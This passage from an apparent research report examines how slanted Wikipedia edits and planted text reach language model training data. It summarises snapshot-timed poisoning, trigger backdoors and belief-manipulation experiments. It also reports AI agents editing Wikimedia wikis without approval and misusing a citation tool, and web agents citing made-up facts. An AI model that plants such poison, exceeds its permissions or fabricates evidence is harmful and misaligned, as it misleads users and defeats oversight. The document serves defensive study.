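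For about 1.9 million articles, the researchers checked whether Ruwiki's version matched any version in the Russian Wikipedia's history. If it didn't, they found the last version the two sites shared and listed every sentence Ruwiki's editors had added, deleted or changed since. They also compared categories, references and images.

Ruwiki's editors had altered 33,664 articles, which made up 1.75 percent of the total but drew 14.2 percent of the Russian Wikipedia's page views. In nearly half of these articles, they had changed only formatting, categories, references or similar details. About 44 percent of the changes concerned occupied territory, international sanctions or the vocabulary of the war in Ukraine. For instance, editors replaced "Donetsk Oblast" with "Donetsk People's Republic" and removed words such as "invasion". These proportions are approximate because the same language model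 summarised the changes, named categories for them and checked whether each change fitted its category.

On Ruwiki, 53 percent of edits took place on weekdays between 8:00 and 17:00 UTC, compared with 40 percent on the Russian Wikipedia. Trokhymovych and colleagues suggest that Ruwiki may use paid staff, or that its editors may live in fewer time zones. The difference is clear for the whole site, but timing would be weak evidence about an individual editor because many ordinary volunteers also edit during those hours.

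The study shows how a small number of changes can affect a large share of what people read. It is weak evidence of how easily anyone could find similar changes on Wikipedia itself, because the researchers knew where to look and what Ruwiki's editors were trying to do. No version in a Wikipedia article's history is a neutral original, and many political articles had a slant from the start, so comparing versions can show what changed but not which version is fairer.

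### AI agents as investigators

Judging fairness requires reading the sources, which language models can do quickly. In *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested how well eight AI agents (language models that can open web pages and take actions) investigate suspicious activity. Their benchmark, MIRAGE, has 750 tasks, 300 of which involve a simulated Wikipedia. The experiments used a sample of 115 tasks from Wikipedia, online shopping and Reddit, so the Wikipedia results depend on fairly few cases.

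In each Wikipedia task, the agent reviewed a flagged edit to an obscure article. The first page it saw was often misleading, and it had to visit three or four articles to find the decisive evidence. Some edits came from people connected with the subject who had softened criticism of it. Others were part of coordinated campaigns, or cited real sources for invented claims. The test also included legitimate edits that an automatic filter had wrongly flagged.

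The agents' decisions scored between 41 and 62 percent, with partial credit for acceptable alternatives. The agents visited about 30 percent of the required pages on average, but the starting page, which loaded automatically, accounted for most of that, and they rarely opened the other articles. Hints about where to look raised the share of required pages visited by only 3.2 percentage points on the Wikipedia tasks and did not consistently improve the decisions.

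The agents cited made-up facts in 12.6 percent of all runs, including those on shopping and Reddit. This is a serious problem for an investigator, because a false accusation with convincing details could get an innocent editor blocked.

The eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are older than today's strongest models, and newer ones may investigate more thoroughly. The tasks also had known right answers, whereas experienced editors can disagree about how much space an article should give to a river fine.

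### The cases nobody caught

Detectors are trained on manipulation that somebody has already found. Kumar and colleagues trained theirs on hoaxes that editors had exposed, the sockpuppet study used accounts that someone had reported, and Miller and colleagues studied editors administrators had blocked. Revert models are trained to treat an edit as acceptable if it was not reverted. Framing that nobody noticed is therefore included among the examples of normal editing, which trains the detector not to flag similar text.

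A detector tested only on campaigns that editors have already discovered can look far better than it is. Suppose editors have discovered only the ten clumsiest of 100 campaigns to slant articles. The detector recognises nine of those ten but only four of the other 90. Its developers will report that it finds 90 percent of campaigns, when it finds 13 percent. They cannot notice the error, because the other 90 count as ordinary editing in their data.

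Kumar and colleagues ran their hoax-detection program on Wikipedia's entire history and found an article about Steve Moertel, supposedly a popcorn entrepreneur born in Cairo. The article had survived for six years and 11 months before an editor confirmed it was a hoax and deleted it. Until then, any collection of articles assumed to be genuine could have included it.

A better test would use edits whose purpose is known whether or not anyone caught them. The 125 animal welfare edits that Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck studied would make a small test. Researchers could run the revert models on those edits and on similar edits by people with no cause to promote, and compare the scores. Experts could also review a random sample of articles for slant, although that would be slow and they might disagree.

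### Why rare groups cause false alarms

A detector that performs well on a test with equal numbers of coordinated and ordinary accounts can be nearly useless when coordinated accounts are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a program flags 90 percent of coordinated accounts and wrongly flags 5 percent of ordinary ones. The table shows how its results change as the share of ordinary accounts grows.

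| Accounts examined | Coordinated accounts flagged | Ordinary accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 coordinated, 100 ordinary | 90 | 5 | 95% |
| 100 coordinated, 200 ordinary | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 100 coordinated, 99,900 ordinary | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

The first row has the same balance as the data for the hoax classifier, and the second is close to the mix in the sockpuppet investigations. The third is more like a search of a whole website. The program is equally good in all three, but in the last one about 55 innocent people are flagged for every coordinated account. The general formula is

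share of flagged accounts that are coordinated = (c × b) / (c × b + f × (1 − b))

where b is the proportion of all accounts that are coordinated, c is the proportion of those that the program catches, and f is the proportion of ordinary accounts that it wrongly flags. Here b is 0.001, c is 0.9 and f is 0.05. Even if f fell to 0.001, or one ordinary account in a thousand, slightly more than half of the flagged accounts would be innocent.

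A second check helps if it relies on different evidence. If another program with the same error rates examined only the flagged accounts, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, about 81 coordinated and 250 ordinary accounts would remain, so about a quarter of the remaining accounts would be coordinated. In practice, the two programs would probably make some of the same mistakes, because hobbyists who edit the same pages can also share sources. Wikipedia's sockpuppet investigations also work in stages, and require evidence of suspicious behaviour before anyone looks at private technical data.

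The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. A patroller who checks a harmless edit loses a few seconds, but a volunteer administrators wrongly block may never come back. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* warns against models that unfairly target newer editors. One person Miller and colleagues interviewed thought accusers were also at risk, because anyone who called another editor a state agent was more likely to be punished than the editor they accused.

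### Edits by AI agents

Software can also make the edits. In 2026 Gizmodo reported on an AI agent that Wikipedia had banned. The agent then wrote about the ban, but its owner admitted that he "might have suggested" that it do so. Detecting that a machine made an edit therefore doesn't show whether a person suggested it.

On October 5, 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation announced that it had found edits by agents it believes OpenAI operated. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the statement at length. Nobody had asked for the community approval that bots need. None of the edits were on pages that general readers see, and almost all were tests in "sandboxes", areas set aside for practice. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, which the Foundation believes was an attempt to use the tool to fetch data from other websites. Greig's *Wikimedia Foundation*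 (2026) reports that OpenAI did not respond to The Record's request for comment.

There is no sign that these agents tried to slant an article, but the incident is more informative about detection. *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Foundation began investigating after reading reports about agents on other sites, and that it expressed concern about how much effort it took to investigate and attribute the activity. The same agents had made millions of automated requests and may have contributed to a partial outage of Wikidata's query service in May, five months before the announcement.

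## How much Wikipedia text enters training corpora

Wikipedia supplied about 3 percent of the training text for GPT-3 in 2020, but only 0.04 percent of the pretraining text for Olmo 3 in 2025, so a single article is a tiny part of a modern corpus. A slanted paragraph can still easily enter one, because developers usually start from a copy of the whole encyclopedia, and a paragraph that lasts a year will be in almost any copy they take during that year.

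### Wikipedia's share of known corpora

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that OpenAI had 3 billion tokens of English Wikipedia for GPT-3. That was about 0.6 percent of the text it had collected, but OpenAI made Wikipedia 3 percent of the training mixture. The model was trained on the Wikipedia text 3.4 times, and on less than half of the filtered web pages. OpenAI sampled more often from sources it considered better, and accepted that this would cause a little overfitting (learning particular texts too closely).

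*The Pile* (2021) describes an open corpus that includes three copies of Wikipedia, which raises Wikipedia's share of the text from 0.8 to 1.5 percent. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) puts Wikipedia's share of the training data at 1 percent for DeepMind's Chinchilla, and *LLaMA* (2023) reports 4.5 percent for Meta's first LLaMA models.

The share is much lower in two corpora from the Allen Institute for AI. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) count 4.3 billion tokens from Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks among the 3,059 billion in Dolma. The final mix of Dolma 3, the corpus for Olmo 3, is about twice as large but has only 2.5 billion tokens from the two sites.

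| Corpus or model | Wikipedia's share of the text | Passes over Wikipedia | Passes over the main web collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3% | 3.4 | 0.44 |
| The Pile (2021) | 1.5% | 3 | 1 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1% | 3.4 | 1.24 |
| LLaMA (2023) | 4.5% | 2.45 | 1.1 |
| Dolma, as published (2024) | 0.14% | 1 | 1 |
| Dolma 3, final mix (2025) | 0.04% | 0.68 | 0.55 |

Another figure cited for Dolma 3 is 0.067 percent. This is the share of documents rather than tokens, in the pool from which the developers drew the final mix. Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up 6.67 million of the pool's 9.97 billion documents. Their share of the tokens is lower because their articles are shorter than the average document.

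These percentages understate Wikipedia's importance for obscure subjects. If the corpus has only 20 pages about Pellworth Foods, the fictional maker of ready meals, and one of them is its Wikipedia article, that article is 5% of the pages about the company, however large the rest of the corpus is.

### Whether developers still upweight it

Brazilek and colleagues state that Wikipedia is in nearly every major training corpus and that developers weight it more heavily than web pages. This was true of GPT-3, The Pile, Chinchilla and LLaMA, but it is not a general rule. In Dolma 3, Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up 0.040 percent of the tokens in the pool and 0.042 percent in the final mix, so their weight was almost proportional to their size. The average web page received slightly less weight, because the developers discarded pages with low quality scores. But they repeated the highest-scoring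 web pages up to seven times, the code about three times, and a collection of mathematical web pages about four and a half times.

According to *Olmo 3*, the developers chose these proportions by training many small models on different mixtures, testing them, and using the results to predict which mixture would work best. The tests emphasised mathematics, code and question answering, so a developer with other priorities might give Wikipedia more weight. Even seven passes over Wikipedia would have raised its share to only about 0.4 percent, because the rest of the corpus is so large.

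Wikipedia's share was much larger in midtraining. Three percent of that phase's 100 billion tokens, or about 3 billion, came from a collection of questions and answers that another language model had written from Wikipedia passages. In pretraining, Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied 2.5 billion tokens. The collection was meant to improve reading comprehension, but its questions can only be about what an article mentions. If the passage on Pellworth covers the river fine and leaves out the treatment plant, the questions will leave out the plant too.

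Much less is known about closed models. In 2024, Soldaini and colleagues wrote that the developers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude had disclosed little or nothing about their training data, in some cases not even its size. Meta had described LLaMA's data mixture in detail but was vague about Llama 2's.

Researchers have tried to infer the mixture of training data from a model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Its vocabulary reflects which sequences of characters were common in the text used to build it. With this method, *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) estimates that 6.7 percent of the text behind LLaMA's tokenizer came from Wikipedia, not far from the 4.5 percent that Meta reported for the model's training data. But it estimates 23.1 percent for books, while Meta reported 4.5 percent. Meta may have built the tokenizer from a different sample. Developers also borrow tokenizers.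 Llama 3's consists mostly of the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, so much of it reflects OpenAI's choice of text. The method is therefore a poor guide to how much Wikipedia text a closed model was trained on.

### Copies and imitations

Wikipedia text also gets into corpora through other websites. Mirrors republish whole articles, and bloggers and journalists quote or paraphrase them.

Developers try to remove the duplicates. Olmo 3's developers deleted exact copies of web pages, then near-copies, and then repeated passages of at least 500 bytes (roughly 80 words), keeping at least one occurrence of each. This reduced the collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. The same process would reduce a hundred identical mirrors of the Pellworth article to about one. The Wikipedia snapshot was a separate source, though, so the article could still be in the corpus twice. OpenAI's developers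 looked for near-copies across sources as well as within them.

Olmo 3's developers kept the page with the latest crawl date from each group of near-copies, which isn't necessarily the page with the latest version of the text. Suppose a mirror copied the Pellworth article in 2021 and never updated it, and Wikipedia's editors later corrected one sentence. If the crawler visited the mirror last, the corpus would keep the uncorrected version.

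These checks do not detect short quotations. If fifty blogs quoted a 15-word sentence about Pellworth's broken promise, each copy would be well below the 500-byte limit. A paraphrase would not match at all.

Dolma 3's developers kept only English web pages, but LLaMA's Wikipedia text covered 20 languages, including Croatian. It came from snapshots taken between June and August 2022, about a year and a half after volunteers banned the leading administrator of the group that had controlled the Croatian edition. The snapshots included any of the group's text that nobody had corrected by then.

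Some developers have also used Wikipedia to decide which other web pages to keep. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) describes training text that included 292 gigabytes of web pages, filtered to match Wikipedia's style, and 12 gigabytes of Wikipedia itself. CCNet, a widely used program for cleaning web text, calculates how well a model of Wikipedia's language predicts a page, and developers often treat a good score as a sign of quality. For LLaMA, Meta trained a classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites from random pages, and discarded web pages that did not resemble the cited ones. Wikipedia editors' choice of sources therefore had some influence on the web pages that made up 67 percent of LLaMA's training mixture.

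A few editors could hardly change such a filter, since it learns from a huge number of pages. These filters measure style, which matters more for framing because a slanted paragraph in calm, encyclopedic prose would score well, as would a copy of it elsewhere. Not all developers filter this way. Soldaini and colleagues relied on simple rules about length, repetition and punctuation, and the developers of Olmo 3 trained their quality classifier on chatbot conversations and answers to questions instead of Wikipedia.

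### Edits timed to a snapshot

Snapshots can preserve edits that lasted only minutes. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) examined how someone could exploit this. At the time, Wikimedia copied the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. The process took most of a day and went through the articles in a predictable order, so an outsider could usually estimate to within about half an hour when a particular article would be copied.

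The researchers compared their predictions with the public edit history, without editing Wikipedia themselves, and measured how quickly editors reverted changes between January 2021 and June 2022. About a third of the reverts came more than an hour after the edit. They estimated that a person who tried once per article could get a malicious edit into the snapshot for 6.5 percent of English articles.

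This estimate is conservative in one respect, because it counts only edits that would have been early enough under the least favourable assumption about when the article was copied. Nobody could change hundreds of thousands of articles in a day without being blocked, so the figure is better read as the chance that one well-timed edit succeeds. In the other language editions studied, the chance ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent. Smaller editions tended to be more vulnerable because Wikimedia copied them faster and on a more regular timetable.

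Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences for Wikipedia. If Wikimedia copied the articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker would have to keep an edit in place all day to be sure of success. Editors take an average of 2.5 hours to find and revert vandalism, so this would protect about 90 percent of articles (1 − 2.5/24). Alternatively, Wikimedia could delay each snapshot and apply any reverts that trusted editors made in the meantime. Editors made half their reverts within five minutes and 90 percent within a day, so a one-day delay would cut the remaining vandalism to about a fifth.

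Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report any change to the snapshots. The defences developers adopted address a different problem. Some image collections are only lists of web addresses, and a new owner of an expired address can replace the picture. Six of the ten collections in the study now publish digital fingerprints of the original images so that users can detect a replacement.

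### Why persistent text needs no timing

If somebody makes an edit at a random moment, its chance of being in a snapshot depends only on how long it lasts and how often Wikimedia takes snapshots:

expected number of snapshots = lifetime of the edit ÷ time between snapshots

If the result is below 1, it is also the probability that at least one snapshot contains the edit. Two snapshots a month are about 15 days, or 21,600 minutes, apart. Vandalism that lasts four minutes, the median in the Signpost study, therefore has a 4/21,600 chance of being in a snapshot, or about 0.02 percent.

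| How long the edit lasts | Chance of being in at least one snapshot | Expected number of snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 0.02% | 0.0002 |
| 1 hour | 0.3% | 0.003 |
| 1 day | 7% | 0.07 |
| 15 days | 100% | 1 |
| 1 year | 100% | 24 |
| 3.7 years | 100% | 90 |

The last row is the median time that citations of retracted papers went uncorrected. Monthly snapshots would halve the expected numbers, which would make no practical difference for an edit that lasts a year.

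A developer normally picks one snapshot, so text that appears in 24 of them is not repeated 24 times in the training data. According to *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022), all the Wikipedia text in the Pile came from the snapshot of March 1, 2020. A long-lived edit will be in whichever snapshot the developer picks, so the contributor who made it doesn't need to know the snapshot schedule or the developer's plans.

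A Wikipedia edit may take time to reach a model. Olmo 3 came out in late 2025, but its Wikipedia text dates from March 2023. An edit made in 2024 could have reached the model only through its web page data, which the developers collected up to the end of that year, or possibly through midtraining.

### From web comments to Wikipedia edits

Most planted text on the web never gets into a training corpus. Graf and colleagues measured how much would get in if someone posted it in the comment sections of ordinary websites. They scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found comment sections on 3.4 percent. To avoid interfering with real sites, they used saved copies of pages, replacing existing comments with planted questions and answers of about 38 words. The planted text survived extraction from the page's code 71.9 percent of the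 time.

They then applied Dolma 3's filters. Rules on properties such as length and repetition kept 28.8 percent of the pages, the English-language filter kept 40.4 percent of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1 percent of what was left, so 5.5 percent passed all three. Multiplying this by the 3.4 and 71.9 percent gives their overall estimate of 0.13 percent.

Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2 percent of the time. The planted text therefore had little effect on whether a page passed, and most pages failed for other reasons.

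Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 percent of Common Crawl's pages is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. However, this assumes that an attacker can post on every page with a comment section. In their survey of comment software, at most 23 percent of such pages had a form that anyone could use without an account. Counting only those pages, with all else equal, lowers the figure to about 0.03 percent, which is less than Wikipedia's 0.067 percent of documents. The attacker's share of tokens would be lower still, because a short comment is a small part of its page.

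The same kind of multiplication works for a Wikipedia edit:

P(included) = P(editors accept it) × P(it is still there at the snapshot) × P(curation keeps it)

Researchers have measured the first term for edits in general. Tran and colleagues' revert rates imply that editors accept about 94 percent of edits by accounts that have edited before, and 65 percent of new accounts' first edits. Nobody seems to have measured the acceptance rate for slanted, well-sourced edits.

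The second term is the least certain because no study has followed individual slanted edits until the slant disappeared. Most of the political articles studied kept their original slant, which suggests that the term is high for text that survives the first few days.

The third term depends on the developer. It was close to 100 percent for The Pile, which included the entire snapshot. For Dolma 3, the developers sampled 4.24 million of the 6.67 million Wikipedia and Wikibooks documents for the final mix, so an article had roughly a 64 percent chance of being used. They removed formatting from this source, and their only filter deleted documents of 25 words or fewer.

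If, for illustration, editors accept slanted edits as often as other edits, and 80 percent of the accepted ones are still there when Wikimedia takes the snapshot, a slanted paragraph by an established editor has about a 48 percent chance (0.94 × 0.8 × 0.64) of being in Dolma 3's final mix. The fair comparison is with a comment that someone has already posted, which has about a 4 percent chance (0.719 × 0.055). If only 20 percent of accepted slanted edits lasted until the snapshot, the Wikipedia paragraph would still be about three times as likely as the comment to be included.

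### What machine rewriting removes

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested whether planted text survives the rewriting. They inserted four kinds of poison into web documents, more than 250 documents for each kind, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

Strings of random characters survived in 1.2 percent of the documents, and word-for-word repetitions of an instruction survived in 1.0 percent. Trigger words for harmful answers survived in 6.7 percent, although the answers themselves survived in 70 percent. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3 percent, according to the language model used to check the results.

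Rewriting thus removes text that looks strange and mostly keeps text that makes sense. The test did not cover framing, but some of the effects rewriting would have on it are predictable. A paraphrase might soften "broke a promise" to "did not meet a target", which would weaken the slant in Pellworth's critical version. The fine would still come first, because the program rewrites each paragraph separately and keeps the paragraphs in order. The program also could not add a mention of the treatment plant, because it works only from the text it is given. Wikipedia articles are already in the style that rewriting aims for, so a developer has little reason to rewrite them.

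### Defences against accepted text

Random snapshot orders and delays work against edits that editors would revert given more time, but not against a paragraph that nobody wants to revert. Digital fingerprints don't help either, since they would only confirm that the developer has the same text as Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues concede that their defences for Wikipedia may not stop gradual changes that "appear valid to human review".

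One proposed defense for the wider web is to trust material only if it appears on many different sites. A false claim might fail that test, but Pellworth's fine would pass because newspapers reported it. Mirrors of the Wikipedia article would make the fine look even better supported.

Graf and colleagues suggest that developers filter text by where it came from, giving less weight to pages on which anyone can post without an account. They designed this filter for web comments and have not tested it. If applied to whole sites, it would give less weight to all of Wikipedia, including its best articles. A developer could be more selective by using the edit history, which links every word to an account, to leave out recent text from new accounts. This would catch many vandals and some sockpuppets, but it would also discard newcomers' corrections and keep everything written by an advocate who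 had patiently built up 500 edits.

Another of their untested suggestions is to compare copies of a page from different dates and treat newly added text as risky. On Wikipedia, a developer might keep only sentences that appear in three consecutive snapshots, meaning they have lasted about 30 days. This would remove nearly all vandalism and most edits timed to a single snapshot, but persistent framing would pass easily. The check could even protect such framing, because a correction would be new text and would be treated as risky for a month.

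The number of people who have edited an article might be a more useful warning sign. Developers could give less weight to pages written mostly by one account and edited by hardly anyone else. But many accurate articles on obscure subjects fit this description, and having more editors doesn't mean that any of them checked for balance. Finding the slant itself would require comparing each article with reliable sources on its subject. Language models could do some of this work, although the agents that Sakib and colleagues tested rarely opened the pages they needed to judge a single edit.

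## How much planted text it takes to change a model

Researchers hypothesize that the effect of planted text on a model could depend on either its share of the training corpus or the number of planted documents. Suppose 250 documents are enough to change a model trained on 10 billion tokens. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would then need 375,000 documents if the share matters, but still only 250 if the number matters.

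Experiments clearly indicate that when the planted behaviour depends on a secret trigger, the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the training data. A framing has no trigger and competes with everything else written about the subject, so its effect probably depends on its share of the text on that subject. In the experiment closest to framing, post-training removed most of the effect.

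### Planting a fixed share

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Yiming Zhang, Rando and colleagues were the first to test whether poisoned pretraining data still affects a model after post-training turns it into a chatbot. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each. Planted text made up 0.1 percent of the total, or 100 million tokens. Post-training used only clean data.

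Three of their four attacks relied on a trigger meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its confidential instructions or comply with harmful requests. The fourth, belief manipulation, had no trigger. Its planted dialogues always favoured one product over its competitor, or gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. The researchers used 50 product pairs and 50 factual pairs. They wrote 50 questions for each pair, trained on 40 and kept ten for testing.

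After post-training, the poisoned models favoured the planted answers about both products and facts more often than clean models did. The gibberish and the repeated instructions also persisted, but compliance with harmful requests did not measurably increase.

The paper's much lower dose, 0.001 percent, is often cited but applies only to the gibberish attack. Training is expensive, so the researchers tried lower doses only with the attack that had worked best, and did not test how little text it takes to change a belief.

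Zhang and colleagues argue that 0.1 percent is a practical dose because someone who tampered with Wikipedia could control up to 0.27 percent of a corpus. They multiplied the 6.5 percent of Wikipedia that Carlini and colleagues considered open to well-timed edits by Wikipedia's share of the corpus, which they give as 4.3 percent. They seem to have mistaken a token count for a percentage, because Soldaini and colleagues counted 4.3 billion tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks in that corpus, or 0.14 percent of it. With that share, the result is about 0.009 percent. In Dolma 3, all of Wikipedia amounts to less than half the dose that Zhang and colleagues planted.

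### Planting a fixed number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) increased the size of the corpus but kept the number of planted documents the same. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each corpus. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and a string of random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase.

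The attack worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but 100 did not work reliably at any size. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's standard corpus and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's, a share about 22 times smaller.

The researchers found the same pattern with a second behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They also planted examples while fine-tuning a finished model, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. Their explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which compensates for the extra clean text.

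It also took somewhat more planted examples to change the model when many of them fell into the same training batch, possibly because the change requires a certain number of separate updates. Edits to different Wikipedia articles would normally end up in different batches, which would make them more effective.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive post-training, but further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

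### Planting a preference between two brands

Graf and colleagues tested something closer to framing in their belief manipulation experiment, which used three pairs of competitors: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the first company, planted 40 and kept 20 for testing. A typical answer reads, "Citroen offers better comfort in their vehicles than Renault."

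The researchers trained models of five sizes on about 40 tokens per weight, so training the largest, with 1.3 billion weights, took about 52 billion tokens. For post-training, they used supervised fine-tuning on clean conversations and safety examples.

The score is the percentage of test cases in which the model assigned a higher probability to an answer favouring the planted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Clean models scored between 51 and 57 percent. The table shows how many percentage points higher the poisoned models scored when the planted text was formatted as a chat between a user and an assistant.

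| Model size (weights) | Before post-training, 0.001% planted | Before, 0.01% | Before, 0.1% | After post-training, 0.001% planted | After, 0.01% | After, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
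| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

At the lowest dose, the largest model's score rose 11.2 points, from 52.5 to 63.7 percent. After post-training, the shift was 2.3 points at that dose and nearly the same, 2.6 points, with a hundred times as much planted text. With only 20 test questions per pair of companies, differences this small could be due to chance.

The researchers also planted the text in less conspicuous forms. One version labelled the parts "Q" and "A", and another had no labels at all. These are the shifts at 0.1 percent:

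| Model size (weights) | Before post-training, Q and A | Before, no labels | After post-training, Q and A | After, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.2 | 17.7 | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| 150 million | 19.2 | 19.4 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| 260 million | 19.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 709 million | 17.9 | 17.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.3 | 18.2 | 2.2 | −0.3 |

The version without labels most resembles an encyclopedia. In the largest model, it produced a shift of 18.2 points before post-training and none afterwards (−0.3). Some of this drop may come from a change in the test. Before post-training, the researchers tested each model with questions in the same format as its planted text, but afterwards they used a chat format. The preference could still be in the weights without affecting the model's answers in chat.

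Even the unlabelled text is quite unlike Wikipedia, since it consists of a question followed by a statement that one company is better. It is also very repetitive. At the lowest dose, the largest model was trained on about 520,000 planted tokens. If each of the 40 texts had about 50 tokens, each appeared about 260 times in the training data.

### Share or number

Graf and colleagues varied the share of planted text, but their results also provide some evidence about the number of planted tokens, because their larger models had larger corpora. The table below pairs models trained on roughly the same number of planted tokens, although the planted share was ten times higher for the smaller model. The shifts were measured before post-training, with the text formatted as a chat.

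| Planted tokens | Smaller model | Shift | Larger model | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 270,000 | 65 million weights, 0.01% | 9.5 | 709 million weights, 0.001% | 11.1 |
| About 560,000 | 150 million weights, 0.01% | 16.0 | 1.3 billion weights, 0.001% | 11.2 |
| About 2.7 million | 65 million weights, 0.1% | 18.6 | 709 million weights, 0.01% | 17.6 |
| About 5.6 million | 150 million weights, 0.1% | 20.1 | 1.3 billion weights, 0.01% | 18.7 |

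In three of the four rows, the shifts are within two points of each other. If only the share mattered, the larger model should have shifted much less, at least in the first two rows, where the effect had not yet levelled off. So the number of planted tokens seems to matter for a preference as well as for a trigger. But the models differ in both size and amount of training text, so the comparison isn't clean. A proper test would be to train models of the same size on corpora of different lengths.

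The share does matter for a model's overall quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models predict clean text after training on a corrupted corpus. Their results roughly follow

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, ε is the corrupted share, and C and a are numbers estimated from the experiments. Both of these numbers changed with the model's size and over the course of training, so a given share of bad text does not have a fixed cost.

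Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent a should normally be 2 if the model's error changes smoothly as corrupted text is added. Training on clean text minimizes the model's error. Corrupted text moves the weights away from that minimum by a distance proportional to ε, and near the minimum the error grows with the square of the distance. In the trained models, however, a was not a whole number. The researchers suggest this is because much of what a model learns comes from rare examples.

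The smooth version of the theory still helps explain why poisoning is hard to notice. Training minimizes the model's overall error, so a small dose ε changes that error only in proportion to ε². A preference between two companies is not minimized, so it can change in proportion to ε, which is far larger than ε² when the dose is small. A model could therefore become biased on one subject without doing noticeably worse on general tests.

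Neither hypothesis explains the result in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), which reports that diluting poisoned data can make it more effective. The experiment used 17 training sets of 970 examples, each containing between 0 and 970 poisoned examples. It tested fine-tuning, where the planted share is thousands of times higher than Wikipedia editors could achieve in pretraining, so it has little direct bearing on the risk they pose. But it is a reason not to assume that more planted text always has a larger effect.

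### Why a framing is different from a trigger

If a trigger phrase appears only in the planted documents, every occurrence in the training data trains the model to respond to it in the same way. Adding a trillion tokens of ordinary text doesn't change this, because none of that text contains the phrase.

A simplified formula shows the difference. Suppose a model learns to continue a text in proportion to the examples it has seen:

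probability of the planted continuation = k / (k + m)

where k is the number of planted examples and m is the number of ordinary examples that continue differently. For a rare trigger, m is zero, so the probability is 100 percent however large the corpus becomes. The only remaining question is whether k is large enough for the model to learn anything, and Souly and colleagues' answer is somewhere between 100 and 250.

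For a framing, m is rarely zero. Suppose 250 planted texts introduce a company with its pollution fine and 750 ordinary texts introduce it differently. The probability that the model starts with the fine is 25 percent. If the corpus grows to include 7,500 ordinary texts about the company, the probability falls to about 3 percent. So the planted texts' share matters here, but it is their share of the text about that company, not of the whole corpus.

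Real models don't copy frequencies this neatly, but an experiment with competing facts found a similar pattern. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on only statements about 52 simple facts, such as which animal runs fastest, varying the share of statements that were false. When 10 percent were false, the models preferred the wrong answer in 5 to 9 percent of cases. This rose to 27 to 33 percent of cases when half were false, and to over 55 percent when at least 90 percent were false.

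Some of the wrong answers at the lowest dose may be mistakes the models would have made anyway. The planted text also had an unusual advantage, because it was among the last text the models were trained on. Even so, the false statements did not outweigh the true ones when they were in the minority.

Competing reliable text doesn't fully protect a model, however. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001 percent of the tokens in a simulated training run on The Pile with medical misinformation. The Pile also contains a great deal of reliable medical text, most of it from the research database PubMed. Harmful answers still increased by 4.8 percent, while scores on standard tests did not change, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of such risks.

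Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that the 2,000 articles Alber and colleagues planted made up a million of 100 billion training tokens. That is eight times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed, for a much weaker effect. Alber and colleagues also made the misinformation deliberately harmful. They tested how the models completed phrases such as "side effects of" followed by the name of a vaccine, not how a post-trained chatbot would answer a patient.

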